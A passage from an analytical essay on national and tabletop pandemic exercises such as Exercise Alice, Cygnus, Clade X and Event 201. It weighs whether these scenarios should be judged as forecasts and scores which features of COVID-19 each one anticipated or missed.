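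- a briefing paper on South Korea's response, including screening at ports of entry;
- a procedure for antibody testing, with a way to scale it up;
- a plan for taking samples from people outside hospital;
- a live system for collecting data from contacts;
- a protocol for starting clinical trials of new treatments quickly.

The remaining actions were smaller or more routine, such as an instructional video on protective equipment. The report's table of actions has a column for who would carry out each one, but it is blank. According to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, the report became public only in October 2021, when an NHS doctor obtained it through a freedom of information request.

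Alice shows that British officials knew which tools a coronavirus would require. It weakens Hallett's finding less than it first appears to, because the script stopped at 50 cases. By March 2016, MERS had killed at least 591 of the 1,652 people with reported infections, but it spreads poorly outside hospitals, so Alice fitted the planners' picture of a small, controllable outbreak. Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four nations tested a non-influenza outbreak on the scale of an epidemic or pandemic. Cygnus took place eight months after Alice, but neither Public Health England nor the Department of Health considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a virus that needed Alice's measures but spread like the one in Cygnus.

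German officials imagined such a virus. The federal government's civil protection risk analysis for 2012, sent to parliament in January 2013, has an annex on a pandemic caused by "Modi-SARS", an invented relative of SARS. In the scenario, the virus comes from Asia, each case infects about three others, and one patient in ten dies. Three waves over three years kill about 7.5 million people in Germany before a vaccine arrives. The government rated the scenario "bedingt wahrscheinlich", or conditionally likely, the middle of five grades.

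The analysis describes slowing the virus by isolating the sick, quarantining their contacts, closing schools and cancelling large events. In its forecast for hospitals, the care needed "exceeds existing capacities many times over". The World Socialist Web Site (2020), a Trotskyist outlet, quoted this line when it accused the government of having done nothing. Later in 2020 a television programme said that the analysis read like a blueprint of the coronavirus crisis. Left-wing members of parliament repeated the remark in *Schlussfolgerungen der Bundesregierung aus der Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012*, a formal question about what the government had learned from the analysis.

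Modi-SARS disproves the claim that governments in general could think only of influenza. It also makes Hammond's defence harder to accept, since a comparable country had found the staff to write the missing scenario. But it was a written analysis that nobody had to act out, and it described countermeasures without giving named bodies tasks and deadlines. Germany did hold a national pandemic exercise in 2007, but its scenario was influenza.

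### Would an influenza plan have been enough?

British officials justified planning for one scenario with the saying "ready for flu, ready for anything". The 2011 strategy said that planners could adapt it to an outbreak such as SARS. This was partly right, because any severe respiratory pandemic calls for masks, spare hospital beds, mortuary space and emergency laws. Officials used a draft influenza bill they had worked on after Cygnus as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But stocks of influenza antivirals did not help, and no existing vaccine could be quickly adjusted to the new virus. Woolhouse judged that the assumption "did not work out well in practice".

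New Zealand is a test of this view because it too entered 2020 with a pandemic plan written for influenza. Thornton and colleagues note that a 2019 index of health security ranked it 35th in the world for preparedness, with the United States first and the UK second. Its government followed the influenza plan at first, but in the second half of March, with testing and contact tracing under strain, it switched to trying to eliminate the virus. It closed the border on 19 March and ordered the country to stay at home from the end of 25 March. By 8 June New Zealand had no known active cases. Over the next two years it avoided the heavy excess mortality seen in Britain and America.

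The switch counts against the idea that an influenza plan was enough, since New Zealand did well by going beyond its own, and against the idea that rehearsing for influenza made failure inevitable. New Zealand's plan already included stages called "keep it out" and "stamp it out", so ministers who wanted to stop the virus were extending an existing aim, whereas British ministers had to reverse their plan's aim. That fits Hancock's account better than the view that planners prepared for the wrong virus. But New Zealand is only one case, and a favourable one, because it is a remote island country that found its first infection on 28 February, when it could already see what was happening in China and Italy.

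Hallett's second report, published on 20 November 2025, covers political decisions during the pandemic and puts more weight on delay. She described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late", and concluded that Britain might have avoided a lockdown if ministers had brought in milder measures sooner. Locking down a week earlier would still have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, according to modelling she cites. The UK Government acknowledged a failure "to respond quickly enough" and to turn scientific advice into coherent policy. Poor planning probably caused some of the delay, because ministers had no agreed point at which to act, but it can hardly explain all of it, since New Zealand's government changed course within weeks.

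### The virus chosen for 2025

Hallett had recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government held the first, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. Its planners chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island rather than influenza or a coronavirus (Department of Health and Social Care, *Pandemic Preparedness*, 2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Every government department and the devolved governments took part in what the health department called the largest pandemic simulation in British history.

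The timetable also differed from Cygnus's. Participants simulated the disease's emergence on 18 September, its containment on 9 October and its mitigation on 30 October, so this time they had to practise trying to stop it. The government's 2026 pandemic strategy follows the same thinking. The Department of Health and Social Care now plans by route of transmission, such as through the air or by insects, instead of by named disease. According to the trade magazine National Health Executive, the strategy also includes support for mass testing and contact tracing, and a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with legal powers for different pathogens.

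The next pandemic is unlikely to be an enterovirus from an island, as in Britain's exercise. If it is influenza, a critic could say that Britain had rehearsed the wrong pandemic again. That complaint would carry less weight than it did in 2020, provided that Britain by then has testing, tracing and legal powers that work for a virus that spreads as fast as influenza. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the exercise's recovery phase would follow in the summer and a full report in the winter, according to Westminster Brief.

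## The view that exercises are not predictions and should not be scored as such

Journalists praised Crimson Contagion because it resembled the events of 2020, and Hallett faulted British planners because their exercises did not. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in Baltimore that stages exercises for senior officials, rejects this kind of comparison. On 24 January 2020, the day after China sealed off Wuhan, it answered questions about whether its latest exercise, Event 201, had predicted the outbreak. It wrote in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that the Center and its partners "did not make a prediction during our tabletop exercise". They had invented a coronavirus pandemic to show the difficulties that "would likely arise in a very severe pandemic".

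If the Center is right, Event 201 deserves no credit for featuring a coronavirus, and Clade X, the Center's exercise from the year before, deserves no blame for featuring a virus that terrorists had built.

### Clade X and Event 201

Clade X was a day-long exercise held in a Washington hotel on 15 May 2018. Ten people, several of whom had held similar jobs, played American leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings. Julie Gerberding, who ran CDC from 2002 to 2009, played its director, and Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, played the majority leader. Nearly 150 guests watched, and the Center streamed the meetings on Facebook.

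In the scenario, a serious respiratory disease appears in Frankfurt and Caracas. Scientists identify a new strain of parainfluenza, a common respiratory virus, with genetic elements of Nipah, a much deadlier one. A fringe group that wants to shrink the human population says it made and released the virus, and the authorities confirm this. The players faced ten policy problems, none straightforward, according to Pandora Report's *Clade X Discussion Panel* (2019). An early problem was whether to limit travel from Germany and Venezuela.

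The Center ended the day with six goals for the United States, listed in *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018). It wanted the country to be able to produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens "within months not years". It also called for a lasting global health security system, a stronger national public health system, and a plan for using every American hospital and clinic in a catastrophe. Finally, it wanted an international strategy for research that could cause a pandemic, and national security officials who were better prepared for outbreaks.

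Event 201 was shorter, at three and a half hours, and its players were more international. The Center held it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation in a New York hotel on 18 October 2019. About half of the 15 players came from businesses, including Lufthansa, Marriott and Johnson & Johnson. George Gao, the head of China's disease control centre, also took part. According to the Center's page on *Event 201*, the name refers to the roughly 200 epidemics the world has each year, with the 201st being the one that becomes a pandemic.

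The scenario begins in Brazilian pig farms, where a coronavirus from bats passes through pigs to people. It spreads in hospitals at first, then rapidly through the crowded poor districts of South American megacities, and air travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. The writers modelled the disease largely on SARS but let people with mild symptoms spread it. Between fictional news bulletins and staff briefings, the players discussed medical supplies, travel and trade, finance and public communication.

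The organisers published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020:

- Governments and companies should agree in advance how businesses will help, for instance with logistics.
- International stockpiles of vaccines and drugs should grow, so that poorer countries get a share.
- Countries and transport companies should keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic.
- Governments should pay for faster development and mass production of vaccines, treatments and tests.
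- Business leaders should press for more spending on preparedness.
- International bodies should prepare to limit the economic damage, including with emergency money for essential parts of the banking system.
- Governments and media companies should develop ways to counter false information before the next pandemic.

The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker that also finances research on AI risk, paid for both exercises.

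### Why the writers leave out the odds

The Center distinguishes these exercises from those that test one organisation's procedures. As its page on *Clade X* explains, it designed them to educate senior leaders, other specialists and the public, which meant giving the players hard choices. If local doctors contained the outbreak in a week, a player acting as Secretary of State would have nothing to decide. Caitlin Rivers, who built the epidemic model for the New York exercise, wrote in *Event 201 Model* (2019) that it showed how a new disease could become a pandemic "in the absence of adequate control measures", so the exercise assumed from the start that control would fail.

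Flight simulator training works the same way. A pilot may face an engine failure in every session. The instructor picks the failure because it is dangerous and practice helps, not because it is likely.

Scoring the Center's scripts as forecasts would also give odd results. The Center counts Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, the smallpox exercises of 2001 and 2005, as forerunners of its two later exercises. As forecasts of the next pandemic's pathogen, the four scripts produced three misses and one hit, Event 201, which became famous because it matched. This is hindsight selection, which means picking, after an event, the one scenario among many that happens to resemble it. The hit was not very remarkable, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses were dangerous, and South Korean officials also chose a coronavirus for their own drill two months after Event 201.

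The comparison with pilots is imperfect because airlines know from their records how rarely engines fail, and can use this to decide how many hours pilots should train for it. A minister who has watched a pandemic exercise still has to weigh pandemics against floods and cyberattacks, and the exercise is little help with that if it doesn't estimate how likely a pandemic is.

### Claims that events can check

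The Center's defence applies to the script, but its statement also made a claim about what "would likely arise" in a very severe pandemic. That claim is a conditional forecast, like Crimson Contagion's warning about masks, and people could check it in 2020, when its condition was arguably met.

The Event 201 recommendations contain several such claims. The organisers wrote that public efforts to control a severe pandemic were "likely to become overwhelmed", that countries "may be reluctant to part with scarce medical resources", and that a fast-moving pandemic could lead politicians to stop the movement of people and goods. All of this happened in many countries within weeks. The first claim deserves the most credit because it commits the organisers to a likely outcome, whereas a claim about what countries "may" do is almost impossible to refute.

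The advice on travel did less well. The organisers wanted countries to keep their borders open to travel as well as trade, and complained that fear had led to "unjustified border measures" in past outbreaks. This advice makes sense only if closing a border usually does more harm than good. New Zealand succeeded with a border that was closed to most travellers but open to goods. The same policy might have failed in Belgium, but New Zealand's success is still evidence against a rule meant for every country.

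Other statements are harder to classify. In the scenario, there is "no possibility" of a vaccine in the first year. The vaccines of December 2020 showed that this was wrong as a description of what science could do, but it needs no defence if it was only a rule of the game. An exercise can be scored fairly only if its writers mark which statements they believe and which they merely stipulate.

The writers would also have to define the condition, in this case a "very severe" pandemic. Event 201's imaginary pandemic killed 65 million people, about three times WHO's estimate for COVID-19. If masks had not run short in 2020, the Center could have replied that COVID-19 was not "very severe". Masks did run short, even in a pandemic milder than the imagined one, so the missing definition doesn't affect the score here, but it could affect the score of a later exercise.

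### Plans that mainly reassure

Leaving plans unscored is riskier than leaving scripts unscored, which does little harm. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke argued that many plans for extreme disasters, which he called "fantasy documents", have no chance of working and serve mainly to persuade the public that somebody is in control.

Clarke's best example is the Alaskan oil industry before the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in 1989. For a spill of 4,000 barrels, its planners expected 400 barrels to evaporate or weather away, skimmers to collect 1,000, and another 1,000 to disperse. The remaining 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover all but 100. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay for his publisher, Clarke objects that none of this came from experience. By his account, nobody had recovered even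 20% of a spill on open water. The planners had taken assumptions that worked for small spills in sheltered water and applied them to a large one.

Clade X and Event 201 both end in catastrophe and could hardly reassure anyone, so they are not fantasy documents in this sense. The label fits some of the British paperwork better, such as the SARS plan that Hallett never obtained and the Exercise Alice list of actions, which named nobody to carry them out. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extended Clarke's argument to the reports officials write after disasters. He thinks officials often write them to prove that someone has "done something".

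Clarke thinks some planning is useful. Mauro Guillén's review (2001) notes that the book includes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm. Guillén also complains that Clarke never quite decides whether fantasy documents have no effect or make matters worse by lowering people's guard. Guillén suspects they make matters worse. Either way, the only way to tell a realistic plan from a fantasy is to compare its claims with experience, so a ministry that does not score its plans gives up the main way of finding out which kind it has.

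### Vivid detail and probability

The Center can decline to state a probability, but its audience will probably form one anyway, and a good story tends to push it up. The best-known evidence comes from two psychologists, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They tested whether people respect the rule that an added detail can't make a story more likely. For two events, A and B, the rule is:

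P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

In one study, 142 students read a description of a woman named Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They had to say whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

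Perhaps respondents took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out in several ways. When they changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked students which option they would bet on, 56% chose the wrong one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a rating scale. Wording may explain part of the original 85%, but much of the error remained.

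Their experiments on forecasts are closer to pandemic exercises. One group estimated the chance of an event in the following year, and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. The first row below comes from a study of 245 students, and the other two from 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The figures are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high guesses.

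| Event in 1983 | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The analysts rated an invasion together with a diplomatic break as more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break. The objection about wording fails here because, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains, each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter statement as "a break without an invasion".

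Like the invasion of Poland, an exercise script supplies a route by which the disaster could happen. Someone who has watched the virus spread from a pig farm to a slum and then onto a flight to Portugal will probably give a pandemic a higher probability than someone who has only heard the word. None of these experiments tested the audience of an exercise, though, and the effect on the students' flood estimates was modest. A frightening exercise might even bring a minister who had never thought about pandemics closer to the truth, but the minister would have no way of knowing when the fright had pushed the estimate too high.

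Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge how likely it is. The Center's organisers wanted gripping scripts, and wrote that they had built Event 201 around "a compelling narrative". They also used a scenario to argue for funding. With three other organisations, they ran a shortened Clade X for congressional staff to show "the need for continued support" for work against infectious disease, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. That is ordinary advocacy, but it works only if the staff come away thinking that a pandemic is likely enough to justify the spending.

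### Sixty-five million deaths

Editors had already confused a Center scenario with a forecast in 2018. The Clade X script ended with 150 million deaths, and its creator said the toll could reach 900 million if vaccine attempts kept failing. Business Insider put the 900 million figure in the headline of *A leading medical institution created a simulation*. The Toronto Sun went further with "Next pandemic could kill a billion people: researchers".

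The same thing happened in January 2020. On 23 January a Business Insider headline said that health experts had issued an "ominous warning" three months earlier, and that "their simulation showed it could kill 65 million people". "It" referred to an imaginary coronavirus pandemic, but a reader looking for news from Wuhan could easily take it to mean the new virus. The Daily Mail reported that experts had "predicted" 65 million deaths in a year and later corrected the article, according to Snopes' *Did Health Experts 'Predict' New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* (2020), published on a day when the known death toll in China was 213.

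Even a careful science journalist used the language of prediction to describe Event 201. In Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (March 2020), Robert Bazell reported that Eric Toner, who had led the exercise, called its model "relatively crude" and said it was only meant to "tee up some discussion". Yet Bazell also wrote that the players had "predicted accurately much of what we are seeing now".

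Others, who already believed that someone had planned the pandemic, saw the exercise as proof. It was about a coronavirus, the Gates Foundation was one of the hosts, the head of China's disease control centre took part, and it was held some ten weeks before Wuhan announced its first cases. In November 2020 a blogger copied out the Center's summary under the title *The Event 201 scenario* (2020), added "#WakeUp", and inserted a remark that the virus was "targeting the poor". The Center had accidentally made matters slightly worse. Rivers' description of the model is dated 11 October 2019, but it opens with a disclaimer about "2019-nCoV", a name that did not exist until January 2020. Someone must have added the disclaimer later without changing the date.

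The suspicion lasted. When the Center held another exercise in October 2022, about an enterovirus from Brazil, the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, introduced it as coming almost three years to the day after Event 201. The damage is hard to measure. The Center says it had stated explicitly that its scenario was not a prediction, but the disclaimer plainly did not reach many readers.

### Putting odds beside the story

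In *A Better Crystal Ball* (October 2020), J. Peter Scoblic, a national security researcher, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, proposed that planners keep writing scenarios but attach forecasts to them. Scenarios help people consider more plausible futures, but may leave them with no idea which to prepare for. Forecasts give odds, but only on narrow questions. Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information, but even the best do little better than guesswork on events three to five years away.

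Their method breaks a distant scenario into a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show whether the world was moving towards it. They took four futures for China in 2050 from RAND, an American research organisation. For the one in which China triumphs, they suggested asking whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. If forecasters raised their odds on most of the questions at once, planners would have reason to take that future more seriously, though no single answer would be strong evidence.

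Each question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Writing such a question is harder than it sounds. Scoblic and Tetlock themselves reported a 68% chance that a COVID-19 vaccine would be "widely available" by 31 March 2021. By that date American clinics had given about 150 million doses, but many states still restricted them by age or occupation, so whether the forecast came true depends on what "widely" means.

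The method suits pandemics less well than the rise of China, which would leave traces for decades, whereas a new virus may give a few weeks' notice. In October 2019 no cluster of questions about Brazilian pig farms would have pointed to Wuhan. Questions about defences would have been more useful, such as whether the American stockpile would hold 100 million high-filtration masks at the end of 2020, or how many days CDC would need to supply every state with a working test for a new virus. Forecasters could have put numbers on these before anyone knew which virus was coming, and ministers could have used the answers to judge how much of the Event 201 script to worry about.

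RAND's forecasting team has since worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, on a five-step method. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, which describes the method, cites Scoblic and Tetlock's article. Its example is a question about how AI will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products.

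## Which features of COVID-19 the exercises contained and which they missed

The organisers of Event 201 did not offer their script as a forecast, but readers can still compare it with the events of 2020. How many matches they find across pandemic exercises depends heavily on which exercises they include, because many had been held by 2019. Thornton and colleagues cite a 2018 WHO survey in which 42 of 104 countries had rehearsed their influenza plans in the previous five years. A critic who searches all of these exercises, and the coronavirus drills as well, will find almost any feature of COVID-19 in at least one of them.

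Hindsight selection can apply to single features as well as whole scripts. Suppose that each exercise has a one-in-four chance of containing any given feature, and that a critic looks for twelve features. A single exercise will contain about three of them on average. Among 20 independent exercises, the chance that at least one contains a particular feature is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, and the chance that all twelve appear somewhere is about 96%. Real exercises copy from one another, which lowers these chances a little. But a writer who takes the coronavirus from one script, the travel ban from another and the mask shortage from a third will make the exercises look prophetic even if none of them was.

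Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (August 2020) credits the exercises with anticipating leaky travel bans, equipment shortages, disorganisation, misinformation and a scramble for vaccines. This is a fair summary of dozens of exercises, but a minister would have attended only one or two of them.

A stricter method judges each exercise separately. A feature counts as foreseen if the script or the organisers' report states it, as partly foreseen if they mention it without working through the consequences, and as missed otherwise. Players' remarks don't count, because 15 experts talking for three hours can bring up nearly anything.

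### Twelve features in four exercises

| Feature of COVID-19 | Clade X | Crimson Contagion | Event 201 | Cygnus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coronavirus | Missed | Missed | Foreseen | Missed |
| Spread without symptoms | Partial | Missed | Partial | Missed |
| Airborne spread | Foreseen | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Shortages of supplies | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen | Partial |
| Closed schools | Foreseen | Foreseen | Missed | Partial |
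| National stay-at-home orders | Partial | Partial | Missed | Missed |
| Border closures | Foreseen | Missed | Foreseen | Missed |
| Mass testing | Missed | Partial | Partial | Missed |
| A vaccine within a year | Partial | Does not arise | Missed | Does not arise |
| False information | Partial | Missed | Foreseen | Missed |
| Partisan division | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Variants and repeated waves | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

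The marks for Clade X come mainly from the slides that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) showed its players, and those for Event 201 from its scenario, background fact sheets and recommendations. The marks for Crimson Contagion come from its scenario and the 33 findings that HHS listed, and those for Cygnus from the lessons that Thornton and colleagues summarise. For these last two exercises, "missed" means only that the feature is absent from these sources. The vaccine row does not apply to them because both simulated influenza, and manufacturers already know how to make a vaccine against a new influenza strain in about six months.

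Clade X and Event 201 each have four of the twelve features marked as foreseen, the most of any exercise. Crimson Contagion has two and Cygnus has none. If we take the best mark in each row across the four exercises, six features count as foreseen and another four as partial. This pooled record looks much better than what a participant in any one exercise could have learned. Cygnus's score is a little harsh, since its organisers were testing whether British influenza plans would cope and had no particular reason to write about borders or variants.

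All twelve features are things that happened, so this method does not penalize an exercise for including events that did not. Clade X included many. In its script, terrorists seize a Jordanian city, several national governments fall, and American officials destroy every liquid and powder they find on incoming international flights. The same slides contain some small details that came true, including people blaming minorities for the disease and states considering cancelling in-person voting. (More than a dozen American states postponed primary elections in the spring of 2020.) Quoting only the details that came true would make the script seem much more accurate than it was.

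### How the virus spread

The imaginary virus in Clade X passes "from person to person through the air", and each case infects two or three others. About half the patients have only a mild illness but are still contagious, and according to a briefing, airport screening may miss both them and people who are still incubating the disease. These features are close to those of COVID-19, but Clade X gets only a partial mark for spread without symptoms because the patients who spread the virus unnoticed have mild symptoms.

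*CAPS* (Adalja and Warmbrod, 2019), the fact sheet on Event 201's imaginary disease, also allows for spread by people with mild symptoms. In Crimson Contagion, some tourists feel well when they board their flights and fall ill on the way home, but HHS does not describe them infecting anyone before they fall ill.

Adalja and Warmbrod also wrote that their virus would spread mostly by respiratory droplets and would be airborne only during certain medical procedures. WHO took much the same view of the real virus. In March 2020 it publicly denied that COVID-19 was airborne, and it did not plainly say otherwise until 2021. People can avoid droplets by keeping their distance, but they need ventilation and good masks against a virus that hangs in the air. An exercise was unlikely to reveal this mistake if its writers shared the health agencies' assumption.

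Clade X included surging public demand for masks, but only as a supply problem. Stern writes in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed* that the exercises generally underestimated how much mask-wearing policies would matter.

### Travel and trade

When the Clade X players considered stopping flights from Germany and Venezuela, they were told that 40,000 people a week travelled from Germany to the United States, that American trade with Germany was worth $170 billion a year, and that 65% of the public wanted travel suspended. Australia, China and Singapore had already suspended travel, though a suspension would violate WHO and World Trade Organization agreements. In the script, the president suspends travel for four weeks, but the United States has its first suspected cases by the next meeting.

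The American restrictions on travel from China in February 2020 went much the same way. Clade X underestimated the scale of the closures that followed. Five months into the exercise's pandemic, air travel has resumed at 43% below its usual volume. In April 2020, worldwide airline passenger traffic was over 90% lower than a year earlier, and most countries had completely closed their borders to foreign tourists.

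Event 201 counts as having foreseen border closures, although its organisers mentioned them to argue against them. They suggested subsidies for critical routes and protective equipment for transport workers to keep travel and trade going. In 2020 most governments turned passengers away but let freight through. Trade in goods fell by only about 5% that year, while passenger air travel fell by about two-thirds. The organisers were broadly right that trade could continue, but a minister who had followed their advice on travel would have been poorly prepared for March 2020, when the urgent questions were whom to let in and where to quarantine them.

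### The vaccine that was supposed to take years

Event 201's scenario ruled out a vaccine in the first year, and the background material shows that this was a real forecast as well as an assumption of the exercise. Hosangadi (2019), in *Medical Countermeasures*, labelled the scenario's antiviral drug "FICTIONAL" but based the outlook for vaccines on real research, concluding that a vaccine would "likely take years to achieve" and was unlikely to arrive in time to control the pandemic.

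Hosangadi had good reasons. Nobody had licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus, and according to the fact sheet, only five trials of vaccines for SARS and MERS had been registered. Ordinary vaccine development could take more than a decade. Some experiments suggested that immunity might be short-lived, or that a vaccine might make a later infection worse. The concern about short-lived immunity proved partly right, since protection against COVID-19 infection faded within months and health services had to offer boosters.

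The lack of earlier coronavirus vaccines was a poor guide to how fast scientists could work in an emergency. SARS had disappeared before anyone could test whether a vaccine protected people from it, and much of the funding then dried up. In 2020 governments paid companies to start manufacturing before the trials had finished, and the epidemic was so large that enough volunteers caught the virus for the trials to show within months whether the vaccines worked. Event 201's organisers had recommended this kind of spending but had not expected such efforts to work so quickly. One of the exercise's players, Jane Halton, chaired the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which helped to fund Moderna's vaccine from January 2020.

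At the Clade X meeting set five months after the first illness, players heard that a company might have enough vaccine for 80% of Americans in another six to nine months, or 11 to 14 months into the pandemic. They were also told that this would be the fastest vaccine ever made for a new virus. But the writers delayed it, and according to Scientific American, more than 20 months passed before a vaccine was available. The earlier date would have made the scenario more like COVID-19, but it would also have made the exercise a less effective warning.

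Players who expected no vaccine also had little reason to consider a year of restrictions. Keeping people apart mostly postpones their infections if a vaccine is years away, but if one arrives within a year, many of them will be vaccinated before they meet the virus. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, estimate that cautious behaviour and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 American lives, compared with a scenario in which no vaccine was developed.

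### Tests that always worked

Clade X covers testing in a single line, where players learn four weeks after the first illness that "CDC developed a PCR test". In Crimson Contagion, HHS listed diagnostics among the supplies that might run short, and Event 201's organisers wrote that countries might need tests for whole populations. None of these documents describes a national health agency sending out a faulty test, as CDC did in 2020. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who took part in Crimson Contagion, told Scientific American that laboratory testing was "often overlooked in these simulations".

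Specialists already knew testing would matter. On 26 January 2020, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center, published a list of urgent preparations that included "very high numbers of reliable diagnostic tests". Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington, thinks his colleagues concentrated on the start of an outbreak, when health workers may still contain it, and on the end, when a vaccine arrives. He thinks they gave less thought to the long period in between, when a country has to find, test and isolate huge numbers of people.

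Another reason may be that an exercise is much easier to run if everybody knows how many cases there are. At the last Clade X meeting, the players see a list of outbreaks by American town, from 25,603 cases around Bethesda and Washington down to 43 in Sherman, Texas. Nobody could have drawn up a reliable list in early March 2020. Officials had to decide whether to close schools and offices without knowing whether their city had 50 infections or 5,000. None of the four exercises seems to have given anyone practice at making decisions with so little information about case numbers.

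### False information and who corrects it

Event 201 deserves its full mark for covering false information. In *Communication in a Pandemic*, Trotochaud and Hosangadi (2019) said false information was likely to be a serious threat in any public health emergency. They cited rumours that had disrupted the Ebola response in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and a deliberate campaign to spread discord about vaccines. They also acknowledged that the known remedies were weak and that governments might turn to harsh ones such as jailing people or shutting down the internet.

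Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frightened people in Iran, where alcohol is illegal, drank bootleg liquor, some of it contaminated with methanol. Within two weeks, more than 1,000 had fallen ill and over 300 had died, according to Iranian media reports cited in Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Countering the Infodemic*. Tara Kirk Sell, who helped lead Event 201, regards this as a classic case of deadly misinformation.

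The Event 201 organisers' solution to misinformation looks weaker in hindsight. They wanted health authorities to "flood media with fast, accurate, and consistent information", employers and faith leaders to pass it on, and media companies to suppress whatever was false. This works only if the authorities know the truth, agree with one another and have the public's trust. The organisers had planned for lies from outside the system, but much of the confusion during the pandemic came from inside it. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks because they did not protect the general public, and five weeks later the CDC advised everyone to cover their faces. President Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that large trials later found to be useless against COVID-19. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, but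 it stopped in May because the question of the virus's origin was still open.

### Politics and variants

Clade X contains political conflict. Massachusetts has imposed a quarantine that the federal government may have to take over, and Arizona's governor resists the president. But Massachusetts agrees to keep its quarantine, and players learn that "the Arizona governor relented" after the president met the governors. In 2020 and 2021 such disputes lasted much longer and increasingly followed party lines, until party affiliation became one of the best predictors of whether an American adult had been vaccinated. According to Scientific American, no simulation explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own public health agency. Event 201's closing news bulletin came a little closer to the public mood by warning of a lasting loss of faith in government and the media.

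Event 201's scenario stops after 18 months, with the pandemic slowing because the virus is running out of people to infect. Stern contrasts this ending with the actual pandemic, in which Delta was becoming dominant around the world 18 months after the first reports from Wuhan, and Omicron was still five months away. The German government had already described three waves in its 2012 Modi-SARS analysis, but an exercise that lasts a morning or a day leaves little time for more than one.

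### Two scenarios that did better on particular features

The Johns Hopkins Center published its SPARS scenario in 2017 and set it in 2025. SPARS is a story for readers, with no players making decisions. SouthGATV's *Experts predicted a coronavirus pandemic years ago* recounts how, in the scenario, several Americans die of an unknown illness after returning from Asia, and the CDC identifies a new coronavirus with no rapid test, treatment or vaccine. When a vaccine, Corovax, becomes available, many people refuse it, and officials have to work out how to answer them.

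SPARS's account of vaccine refusal matches 2021 better than anything in the four exercises. Clade X assumed the opposite problem, too many people wanting too few doses, and its players were asked whether nurses, the elderly or the winners of a lottery should come first. That was a real question in January 2021, but by the summer American clinics had more doses than people willing to take them. SPARS did miss the partisan pattern of refusal, since its refusers come from several separate communities and not mainly from one political party.

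The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran an exercise in October 2019, the same month as Event 201. About 20 experts in health, security and economics worked through a pandemic of a new, highly transmissible coronavirus, as Hicks and Brannen described in March 2020 in *We Predicted a Coronavirus Pandemic. Here's What Policymakers Could Have Seen Coming*. Brannen said in WUSA9's *Meet the people who predicted Coronavirus last October* that they had assumed markets would panic before the disease had much effect, and that governments would need "extraordinary measures to prop up economies". Both happened in 2020. American share prices began falling in late February, when the country had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and Congress passed a rescue package of about $2 trillion a month later.

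The economic part of the CSIS exercise was good foresight, but the claim that it predicted the pandemic was much too strong. WUSA9 reported that the institute had predicted the pandemic "by name", although "coronavirus" is the name of a family of viruses known since the 1960s. In *Ahead of the Game* (Brannen and Hersman 2020), CSIS promoted a video about a "prescient" simulation that was "chillingly similar" to COVID-19. Two months earlier, the Johns Hopkins Center, whose exercise matched COVID-19 equally well, had publicly denied making any prediction. CSIS would hardly have released a video about its foresight if the next pandemic had been influenza. This is a case of hindsight selection, in which the organisers of a matching exercise usually come forward and the organisers of the others are not interviewed.

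Luck probably doesn't explain all the matches, though. Four scenarios in about two years, including Event 201 and the South Korean drill, featured a new coronavirus. This suggests that many specialists considered one a leading candidate for the next pandemic, even if influenza was still the usual choice.

### Did the misses share a cause?

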